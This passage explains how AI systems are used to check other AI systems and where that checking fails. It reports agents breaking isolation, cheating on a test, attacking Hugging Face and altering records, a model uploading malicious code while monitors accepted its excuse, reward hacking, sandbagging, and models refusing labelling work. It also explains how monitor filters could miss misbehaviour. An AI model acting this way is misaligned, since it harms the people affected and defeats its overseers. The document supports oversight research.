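A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose 2% of problems defeat every model, and on the rest each model errs 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all $m$ models are wrong is then

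$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.2^m.$$

The share of cases in which every model is wrong falls from 5.9% with two models to 2.03% with five, and adding more models barely reduces it further. Voting cannot produce the right answer in the remaining 2%, because no model on the panel has it.

Multiple-choice tests may make this look rarer than it is, because one of many models will usually hit on the right option. When Chen gave models 79 science questions with the options, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, every model was wrong on 10 of them. (Five language models graded these free answers, which is a little awkward given the subject.)

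### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally takes an answer key, which a verifier often doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without one. They take two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask two models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of claim pairs where this happens is called the *consistency floor*, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

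Suppose the models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. Because the two claims contradict each other, even someone who can't do arithmetic can tell that these six are errors and that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Its answers are wrong but consistent, so someone who doesn't know which claim is true can't distinguish them from correct answers. The true rate of false agreement is 10%, but nobody could tell from the models' verdicts alone.

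More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the consistency floor is the best lower bound anyone can get from such verdicts without further assumptions, and that the verdicts can't rule out that every jointly accepted claim is false. This fits with Wang's proof that nobody can guarantee a good estimate of calibration without labels. The floor can show that two models share errors, but they may share errors even when it is zero.

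On three sets of reading tasks, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, depending on the task. The certified floor was between 2% and 11%, and it will probably be lower for better models. Training a model to answer opposite claims consistently will remove the contradictions, but some of the errors may remain in a consistent form.

The two statements in each pair also have to be real opposites, so that exactly one is true. "The tumour is in the left lung" and "the tumour is in the right lung" don't qualify, because a patient can have tumours in both lungs or in neither.

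To find the remaining errors, reviewers can start with the agreed claims on which the models were least confident. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, 23% of the claims in the lowest tenth by confidence were false, compared with 10% of all the agreed claims. This is a good use of limited expert time, although it will miss any mistake that both models make with confidence.

### A more accurate checker or a more different one

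The best objection to the whole argument is that using a checker from another company, the natural remedy for shared errors, may matter much less than using a better checker. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family was a poor guide to which pairs were safe.

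The comparison was slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, the correlation still fell, but false agreement fell by only about a point with one kind of probe and did not fall with the other.

Suppose the system and the checker each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The formula then gives a false agreement rate of 9.8%. A checker from another family, with the same accuracy but a correlation of 0.26, would lower the rate to 8.2%. A checker with the original correlation that accepted only 15% of false claims would lower it by about the same amount. If the checker from the other family accepted 26% of false claims, the rate would be 9.8% again.

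Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' plain answers to accept as many claims as the probes did. False agreement was then 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the plain answers.

Chen's results also count against choosing a checker just because it is different. Chen formed every trio from 15 models and took each trio's majority vote. On a hard set of questions, the vote was on average ten points less accurate than the trio's best member, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Difference did help among models of similar accuracy. Three such models beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average.

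This objection shows that a different company's name isn't evidence of independence, but independence still matters, especially when errors are rare. If both systems accept 20% of false claims, a correlation of 0.36 makes false agreement 2.4 times as common as it would be with independent errors. If both accept only 1%, the same correlation makes it 37 times as common, because two accurate systems would hardly ever err together by chance. A hospital that wants to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 can't ignore that increase.

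A more accurate checker may also be unavailable. If the system is already the best of its kind, every checker is less accurate, and the value of the check depends on whether the checker errs on different cases. More accurate checkers also tend to share more of the system's errors, if the trend that Goel and colleagues found still holds. In the example with 20% error rates, a checker that accepts 15% of false claims would be slightly worse than the original checker if its correlation with the system were 0.5 instead of 0.36.

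Gorbett and colleagues sensibly recommend measuring both accuracy and shared error on cases like those in real use. But a verifier needs many examples of the system's errors to measure how many the checker catches. If the system errs once in 1,000 cases, collecting 100 errors takes about 100,000 labelled cases. Their study used ready-made claims, and they suspect that errors correlate more when one of the models wrote the text being checked.

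### When a model grades its own kind

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output higher than the output deserves. Some leaderboards leave the judging model out of the ranking for this reason, but Goel and colleagues show that similar models benefit too. They had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

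Shared errors alone can produce this effect. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 80% of questions and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. An exact copy of the judge would score 100%, while a perfect model would score 80%. When Kim and colleagues used models' answers as the answer key, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. So a verifier that relies on the same kind of AI may reject correct work from a better system as well as approve bad work from a similar one.

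### A fresh copy of the same model

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to open a new conversation with the same model and ask it to review the work. The new copy hasn't seen the earlier conversation, so nothing in that conversation can mislead it. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on documents containing planted errors, and found that a second review in a fresh session worked better than a second review in the same session.

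*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) is more cautious about the benefit. It scores reviews on a combination of how many errors they find and how many of their complaints are justified. With one run of uncertain origin excluded, fresh reviews scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Repeating the review isn't a solution either, since a second round in an earlier experiment produced 62% more false alarms.

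A fresh copy of a model has the same weights, so it will tend to repeat whatever the model learned wrongly. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between separate answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If these figures also held for checking, and each checker accepted 20% of false claims, a fresh copy would catch 16% of the system's errors and a different model would catch 46%. A fresh copy is therefore a weak second opinion, most useful for catching random slips and errors caused by a misleading conversation.

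### Objections are easier to check than approvals

Besides agreeing or disagreeing with the system it checks, a verifier that relies on the same kind of AI can produce evidence that doesn't depend on its judgment, such as a formal proof that Lean accepts or an input that makes a program crash. Even debate, in which one model argues against another in front of a judge, relies partly on the hope that a flaw is easier to recognise once someone has pointed it out.

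The lawyers with 400,000 emails could use a second AI in this way. If it finds a damning email that the summary left out, a lawyer can read the email in a minute, and it doesn't matter how similar the two models are. If it finds nothing, the lawyers can only trust its result. Suppose there are 200 damning emails, and the first AI overlooks 10% of them and the second overlooks 5%. If their errors were independent, we would expect one email to be missed by both AIs, but with a correlation of 0.3 we would expect about five.

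## An investigation that depended on AI analysts

In the summer of 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Like the lawyers with 400,000 emails, they had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the reading to an AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their investigation.

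The attack grew out of a test of hacking skills that OpenAI ran in July. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They did so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The agents also altered some of the records that the investigators later had to rely on.

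The investigators wanted to know, among other things, which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published answers.

### Finding the right transcripts

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them.

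The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol as their analyst. By the last visit, OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to get through 1.3 billion tokens in under four minutes. In total, they used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided for free.

Before relying on the transcripts, the investigators had to find out whether any were missing. For the first two visits they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of them to a transcript. That is 20%, but with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and matched 25%, which narrows the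 range to roughly 20% to 30%. Most of the agents' activity in the attack was therefore missing.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time found by searching for any contact with the agents' main message board. The investigators traced another 100 random messages and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. By the rule of three, even if they had matched all 100 messages, up to 3% of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages, or about 1,900, could have come from agents outside the collection.

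This was a good check because it hardly depended on the analyst's judgment. A person can confirm a match by looking at the transcript. If the AI overlooks some matches, the collection looks less complete than it is, which is the safer mistake. The investigators similarly checked their estimates of when each action took place against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

### Mistakes, bias and possible deception

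Most of the analysis was much harder to check. The copies of Sol, which often directed many further copies, looked for patterns, picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Three people could read that many pages in about two days, at three minutes a page, but they couldn't compare it all with the transcripts. Even a short passage was hard to interpret without a lot of context. Wijk and colleagues write that in practice they had to defer to the analysts to a substantial extent.

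The investigators did not notice some of the analysts' mistakes for a while. For example, one copy left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart. This was hard to spot because a chart with missing data can look normal. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary didn't make it clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it replied that the first one may have described the behaviour as *too* concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The second opinion made the bias worse, as one would expect if copies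 of a model tend to make the same errors, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

Wijk and colleagues worry that their report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and make the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

The investigators also had no protection against an analyst that lied. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack and had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted. The investigators suggest that reading the transcripts could have made the analysts more likely to think of colluding with other agents. They didn't notice any lies, but they aren't confident that they would have.

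The investigators documented the mistakes and the bias but only suspected the deception. Any of these problems would most weaken findings that something did *not* happen. Someone with access to the transcripts can check the report's quotations of an agent's reasoning. But the investigators also had Sol search all the transcripts for signs that agents had tried to deceive people or avoid detection. The strongest examples involved things like bland descriptions of malicious files. Wijk and colleagues say these searches can't rule out much clearer examples, especially if there were only a few.

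Using another company's model would have avoided relying on one of the participants. But that model might have made the same mistakes, and OpenAI would have had to give it confidential transcripts.

Better instructions to the AI analysts helped somewhat. The investigators still think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they write that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. Three people reading for ten hours a day could have finished three or four transcripts of a million tokens each in six days. They might have understood those agents better, but they couldn't have worked out how more than a thousand agents had influenced one another.

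### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search that found three break-ins by Claude models but overlooked a fourth. Anthropic began the search after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. Anthropic says it wanted to disclose incidents quickly and relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts. So both companies' first difficulty was choosing what to read, and reading the chosen transcripts more carefully would not have helped.

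In the wider search, Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again was a useful but small test. If a search catches a share $s$ of such incidents, it finds all four with probability $s^4$, which is still about 5% when $s$ is 0.47. By the same convention as the rule of three, the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of such incidents. The four may also have been easier to find than most, since Anthropic already knew about them.

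The search also left room for less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes some of these. In one group of cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in another it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the four break-ins and says that the cases it has identified had minimal impact. They are still evidence about whether Claude stays within its limits, though they add nothing new about break-ins.

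Anthropic's monitors had a bias similar to Sol's. In the most worrying of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic later tested whether its AI monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning caught the other three but missed this one, because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody would be harmed.

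People made a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

By then, Anthropic had tested the explanation by experiment. It reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, changing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed what the model did, although the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. If a belief that nothing was real had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made more difference. This experiment is stronger evidence than another reading of the transcript by a person or an AI. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such an experiment on the research model behind most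 of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

### Claude's review of a report about Claude

Anthropic also had Claude review the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models, and included the review after the assessment in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

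Claude began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the draft candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

- One section was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the assessment relied, had failed repeatedly.
- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version.

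Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it still published the report.

Claude had far better access than the outside reviewers. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their own review for METR as relatively lightweight, and they couldn't search Anthropic's messages to see what the report had left out. But Anthropic decided what Claude could see, and Mythos 5 was one of the main models that the assessment covered. So Claude's access was not independent of Anthropic, and its errors were probably not independent of those of the models it was assessing. It is less clear what a model could gain from a favourable finding, but a reviewer's judgment of itself is a poor basis for trust whether or not it has something to gain.

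The criticisms are still useful because Anthropic's staff can check whether the data mechanism failed. The judgment "largely faithful" is much harder for them to check, since it depends on everything Claude read and whether it overlooked anything. The public is in a worse position because it can't judge whether Claude was right about the redacted incident's importance without seeing the incident.

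### A test against human labels

None of these reviews shows how often an AI auditor is right, and measuring that requires cases where the correct answer is known. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used agent transcripts in which METR's human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour. They looked at two main kinds of misbehaviour.

*Reward hacking* means cheating on a task to get a high score. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program to solve a contest problem, but it edited the grading function so that every submission would pass. All the AI auditors recognised this as reward hacking. *Sandbagging* means hiding one's capabilities, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous skills.

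Hall and Thompson compared the auditors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that each auditor wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts. At this rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

The figure for sandbagging may not apply to real use. Most of the examples came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, and the researchers then removed those instructions from the models' reasoning. A model that decided to sandbag without being told might leave different traces. The human labels may also contain mistakes that the auditors share.

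Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have worked, but they kept METR's original wording so that they could compare results. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem at first, when safeguards against hacking interfered with Sol's analysis. OpenAI gave them a version without those safeguards, and they call this crucial for their work. So a verifier who uses a company's model may need that company's permission just to have the model read the evidence.

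### When misbehaviour is rare

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but it produces a huge number of false alarms when most runs are innocent. Suppose agents complete a million runs, and 1,000 of them involve sandbagging. An auditor that catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
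| Good runs | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,750 | 949,250 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 50,750 flagged runs, or 1.6%, are actually bad. People would have to read more than 60 flagged runs, on average, to find each one.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses figures from Anthropic's monitoring of its models inside the company, where AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour and people review about 50 cases a week. A second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms.

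In the example above, such a filter would leave about 270 false alarms. If it also discarded half of the 800 bad runs the auditor caught, about 60% of the remaining 670 flags would be real. People reading 50 flags a week could finish in 14 weeks instead of nearly 20 years, but they would never see 600 of the 1,000 bad runs.

thezvi argues that this is probably acceptable if the filter loses cases at random. A model that misbehaved ten times, with a 40% chance of detection each time, would get caught at least once with a probability of more than 99%. The danger is that the missed cases follow a pattern. A model whose misbehaviour always looked innocent to the filter could misbehave a thousand times without anyone finding out.

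Anthropic used an AI auditor in another case where people had to read very little. For eleven months, its filters for biological weapons content had not run on about 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 later reviewed everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but that result can't show how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

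Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case. The first part of this needs a qualification. If an auditor catches a share $s$ of the bad runs, wrongly flags a share $a$ of the good ones and flags a share $f$ of all runs, then the share of bad runs is

$$\pi = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

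In the example, $f$ is 5.075%, $a$ is 5% and $s$ is 80%, which correctly gives 0.1%. But if the false-alarm rate were really 4.9%, the same number of flags would mean that 0.23% of runs were bad, more than twice as many. If it were 5.1%, the formula would give a negative number. Nobody is likely to know the false-alarm rate that precisely. A mistake of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters when misbehaviour is common. If 20% of runs were bad, it would change the estimate only from 20% to 20.1%.

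When misbehaviour is rare, people can read a random sample of the flagged runs. If they read 1,000 of the 50,750 flagged runs, they would expect to find about 16 bad ones. From this they could estimate that the auditor had caught about 800 bad runs, give or take 400. This estimate is rough but often good enough to decide whether a problem deserves attention.

Estimates of how common something is also depend on how the auditor interprets the question. Sol found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in altering their records. Wijk and colleagues think it applied the criteria too narrowly, and some earlier searches with looser criteria had given about 50%. Either figure supports the conclusion that this interest was common, but neither is a precise measurement.

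An AI audit can't show that it missed nothing. In the example, the auditor missed 200 runs among the 949,250 it didn't flag, or about one in 4,750. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged runs would probably contain none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, people would have to read about 14,000 runs, which would take one person seven years at an hour per run. To establish that the auditor had missed nothing, they would have to read all 949,250.

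## Who checks the checker

In the audits of OpenAI's and Anthropic's transcripts, one AI checked another, and people then had to decide whether to believe the checker. They could have brought in a third AI to check the second, but then they would have had to decide whether to believe the third. The general argument goes like this:

1. People should check a result from an opaque system before they rely on it.
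2. The verdict of an opaque checker is itself a result from an opaque system.
3. So people should check that verdict too, and then the verdict of whatever checks it.
4. A chain like this runs on forever, turns in a circle, or stops at something that people accept on other grounds.

A chain of checkers can't go on forever, and having two models check each other adds little, because neither will catch a mistake that both make. Checking therefore has to stop at something trusted on grounds other than a further check. Philosophers have known since antiquity that all justification has this problem. Verification is still possible, because those other grounds may be very good. A proof kernel, for example, is a good place to stop because it is small enough for people to audit. The question is what could serve as the stopping point when there is no formal proof.

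### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Programmers met this regress long before language models. People write software as readable source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the string of numbers that the computer runs. Hardly anyone reads executables, so auditors read the source and trust the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how someone could exploit that trust.

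The attacker first changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice. So the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a new version of itself. After compiling this once, the attacker deletes both changes from the source. Every compiler built with the corrupted one will then be corrupted too, even though its source is clean. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the attacker could have picked a lower-level program or the microcode inside a chip, where the change would be harder to find.

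In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) replied with a test that uses a second, independently built compiler. Suppose compiler A was built from its own source by an earlier copy of itself. The auditor translates A's source with the second compiler, T, producing an executable, B. B's code will differ from A's because T translates differently, but B should behave like A because both come from the same source. The auditor then uses B to translate A's source again, and the result should match A bit for bit. If A contains a hidden backdoor and T didn't insert the same one, the two won't match. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that had a backdoor.

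T doesn't have to be a good compiler, or even an honest one. It only has to be free of tricks that affect this one job. Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs, might seem to count against this. Wheeler answers that their programs had to handle a million different inputs, where honest programmers can easily make the same mistake, whereas T handles one input, and two teams are very unlikely to write the same elaborate backdoor by accident. So the chain stops at a modest assumption, and an auditor who doubts it can repeat the test with a third compiler. (The test shows only that A matches its source. Somebody still has to read the source.)

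This remedy doesn't carry over well to neural networks. A network's closest equivalent to source code is its training program and data, and reading those doesn't reveal what the network will learn. Two independently trained models will also disagree about many questions even if nobody has tampered with either, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering.

### Grading a sample by hand

A more practical place to stop is human judgment of a small sample. Suppose a company has an AI grader mark 20,000 answers that a model gave to tax questions, and the grader passes 82% of them. Accountants then mark 400 of the answers, chosen at random, without seeing the grader's verdicts:

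| | Accountants pass | Accountants fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader passes | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| AI grader fails | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Total | 296 | 104 | 400 |

The grader wrongly passed 44 answers and wrongly failed 12, so it was too generous by 32 in 400, or 8 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is 82% − 8% = 74%. In general, if $g_i$ is the grader's mark for answer $i$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), $h_i$ is the human mark and $\bar g$ is the grader's pass rate on all the answers, the estimate from $n$ human marks is

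$$\hat\theta = \bar g + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - g_i).$$

Its 95% margin of error here is about 3.6 points. The accountants' 400 marks alone would give a margin of 4.3 points, so adding the grader's 20,000 marks helped less than adding 180 more human ones would have. A grader that disagreed with the accountants on only 2% of answers would cut the margin to about 1.4 points, which would otherwise take nearly 3,900 human marks.

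This method ends the regress for the pass rate. The correction works however opaque the grader is, even if it shares all of the model's mistakes, as long as the sample is random and neither AI can tell which answers the accountants will mark. But about 13% of the answers the grader passed are wrong, and the company doesn't know which ones unless the accountants marked them.

It also depends on the accountants being able to mark the answers. Suppose they can judge only 70% of the questions because the rest are too complicated, and the corrected pass rate for that 70% is 80%. Then correct answers to those questions make up 56% of all the answers. All or none of the remaining 30% could be right, so the overall rate is between 56% and 86%. Marking thousands more of the easier answers wouldn't narrow this range. The company could assume that the grader is equally generous on the hard questions,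 but nobody has checked that, and one would expect it to differ on those questions.

If the accountants guess instead of admitting they can't judge, the result looks precise but measures how well the model persuades them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, object to AI checking AI because it has "no external ground truth". They propose writing down the AI's patterns of reasoning, with evidence and limits, in records that people can inspect and endorse. These records could make some answers easier to judge, but an endorsement is still a human label, only as good as the person's ability to spot a mistake.

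### Questioning a more powerful prover

A weak verifier can sometimes check a much more powerful machine without trusting it. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks the machine, called the prover, a series of partly random questions. An honest prover can always answer them, and the verifier will almost certainly catch a dishonest one.

The most important example is the sum-check protocol, which can check the number of ways to make a logical formula true. For the formula "x or y", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial $g(x,y) = x + y - xy$ equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Its four values therefore add up to the number of ways, which is 3. Suppose a dishonest prover says 4. The prover and the verifier do their arithmetic modulo the prime number 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

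1. The verifier asks for $g(X,0) + g(X,1)$ as a formula in $X$. The true formula is $X+1$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would expose the lie. So the prover sends a false formula whose values add up to 4, such as $2X+1$.
2. The verifier confirms that 1 + 3 = 4 and picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37. The prover's formula now implies that $g(37,0) + g(37,1)$ is 75. It is really 38.
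3. The verifier asks for $g(37,Y)$ as a formula in $Y$. The prover again has to lie, with a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 75, such as $Y+37$.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 20. The prover's formula gives 57. The verifier then works out $g(37,20)$ herself. It is 37 + 20 − 740 = −683, which leaves a remainder of 24, so she rejects the claim.

The prover escapes detection only if a random number falls where the false formula and the true one agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 101 at each step, or about 2% overall. A larger prime makes it negligible.

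The verifier could have counted two variables' combinations without the protocol, but 300 variables have $2^{300}$ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The protocol takes only 300 rounds for these, and the verifier still evaluates the polynomial just once.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan discovered this protocol, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a verifier with random numbers and a reasonable amount of time can check a "yes" by questioning a prover of unlimited power. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. These problems include working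 out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly, which is probably far beyond what the verifier could do alone.

The chain of checks ends here in arithmetic and random numbers, which are about as reliable a basis as a check can have. But the question must be exact enough to express as a polynomial that the verifier can evaluate, and nobody has done that for whether a patient has a tumour. The prover may also need an impractical amount of computing power.

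Questioning a chatbot about its answer resembles an interactive proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to *consultancy*, an experimental set-up in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge asks it questions. In the experiments the paper cites, judges did worse with a consultant than with two opposing debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The sum-check protocol works because each lie commits the prover to another, more specific lie, until the last one is simple enough for the verifier to test herself. Conversation lacks this feature, so a chatbot can keep giving plausible replies without ever making a claim that the person can test.

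### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to reach such a claim on less formal questions. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large piece of code. One AI writes the code, and the other says that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the second disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can look that up without understanding the rest.

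In theory, the judge needs to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much. Suppose the question is what a circuit of $s$ simple logic gates outputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob either accepts this or points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then checks the values of its output and two inputs. That takes $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates. The paper also proves that debate can handle essentially everything in PSPACE with the judge reading only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size.

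These results assume that Bob can find the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what happens when he can't, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, each of which would take Bob a day to check. Bob may know that the answer is wrong, and therefore that at least one step is wrong, without being able to say which. Alice may not know either. Bob could tell the judge that the argument contains a mistake, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. According to the 2025 paper, this problem arose naturally in experiments.

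The remedy in the 2025 paper is to make Alice find Bob's mistakes instead. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and Bob gives each a probability. Alice then has to pick a probability that she says is too high or too low, and they debate that one. If neither can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, Alice can't reliably show that any of Bob's low probabilities is unreasonable, so she loses. The price is that Alice can also lose with a correct argument if it depends delicately on many small claims. (The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined this delicacy. Three people who are now co-authors found the error and fixed it.)

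In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least a quarter of the papers she counts are incorrect or don't support it. If Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie. After ten such checks, the chance that he has missed every lie is less than 6%. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is this sensitive.

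Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number $\rho$, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If each small claim rests on smaller ones, and the debate goes down $d$ levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of catching a dishonest Alice. If each claim rests on 99 papers or smaller claims, checking everything would mean checking about 9.5 billion claims.

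They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts without any information about how they reach them. So debate will remain unable to establish some true claims, namely those with no sturdy argument in their favour. A mathematical proof is about as fragile as an argument can be, since one wrong step ruins a proof of 1,000 steps, which makes $\rho$ 1,000. Proofs are also what a kernel checks best, so debate and kernel checking complement each other quite well. The hard cases are long, fragile arguments that depend on human judgment at every step, such as a chain of inferences about what a dead author meant.

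### What happened when researchers tried debate

In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but much less when the judge could see everything. So some of the benefit came simply from giving the judge more information.

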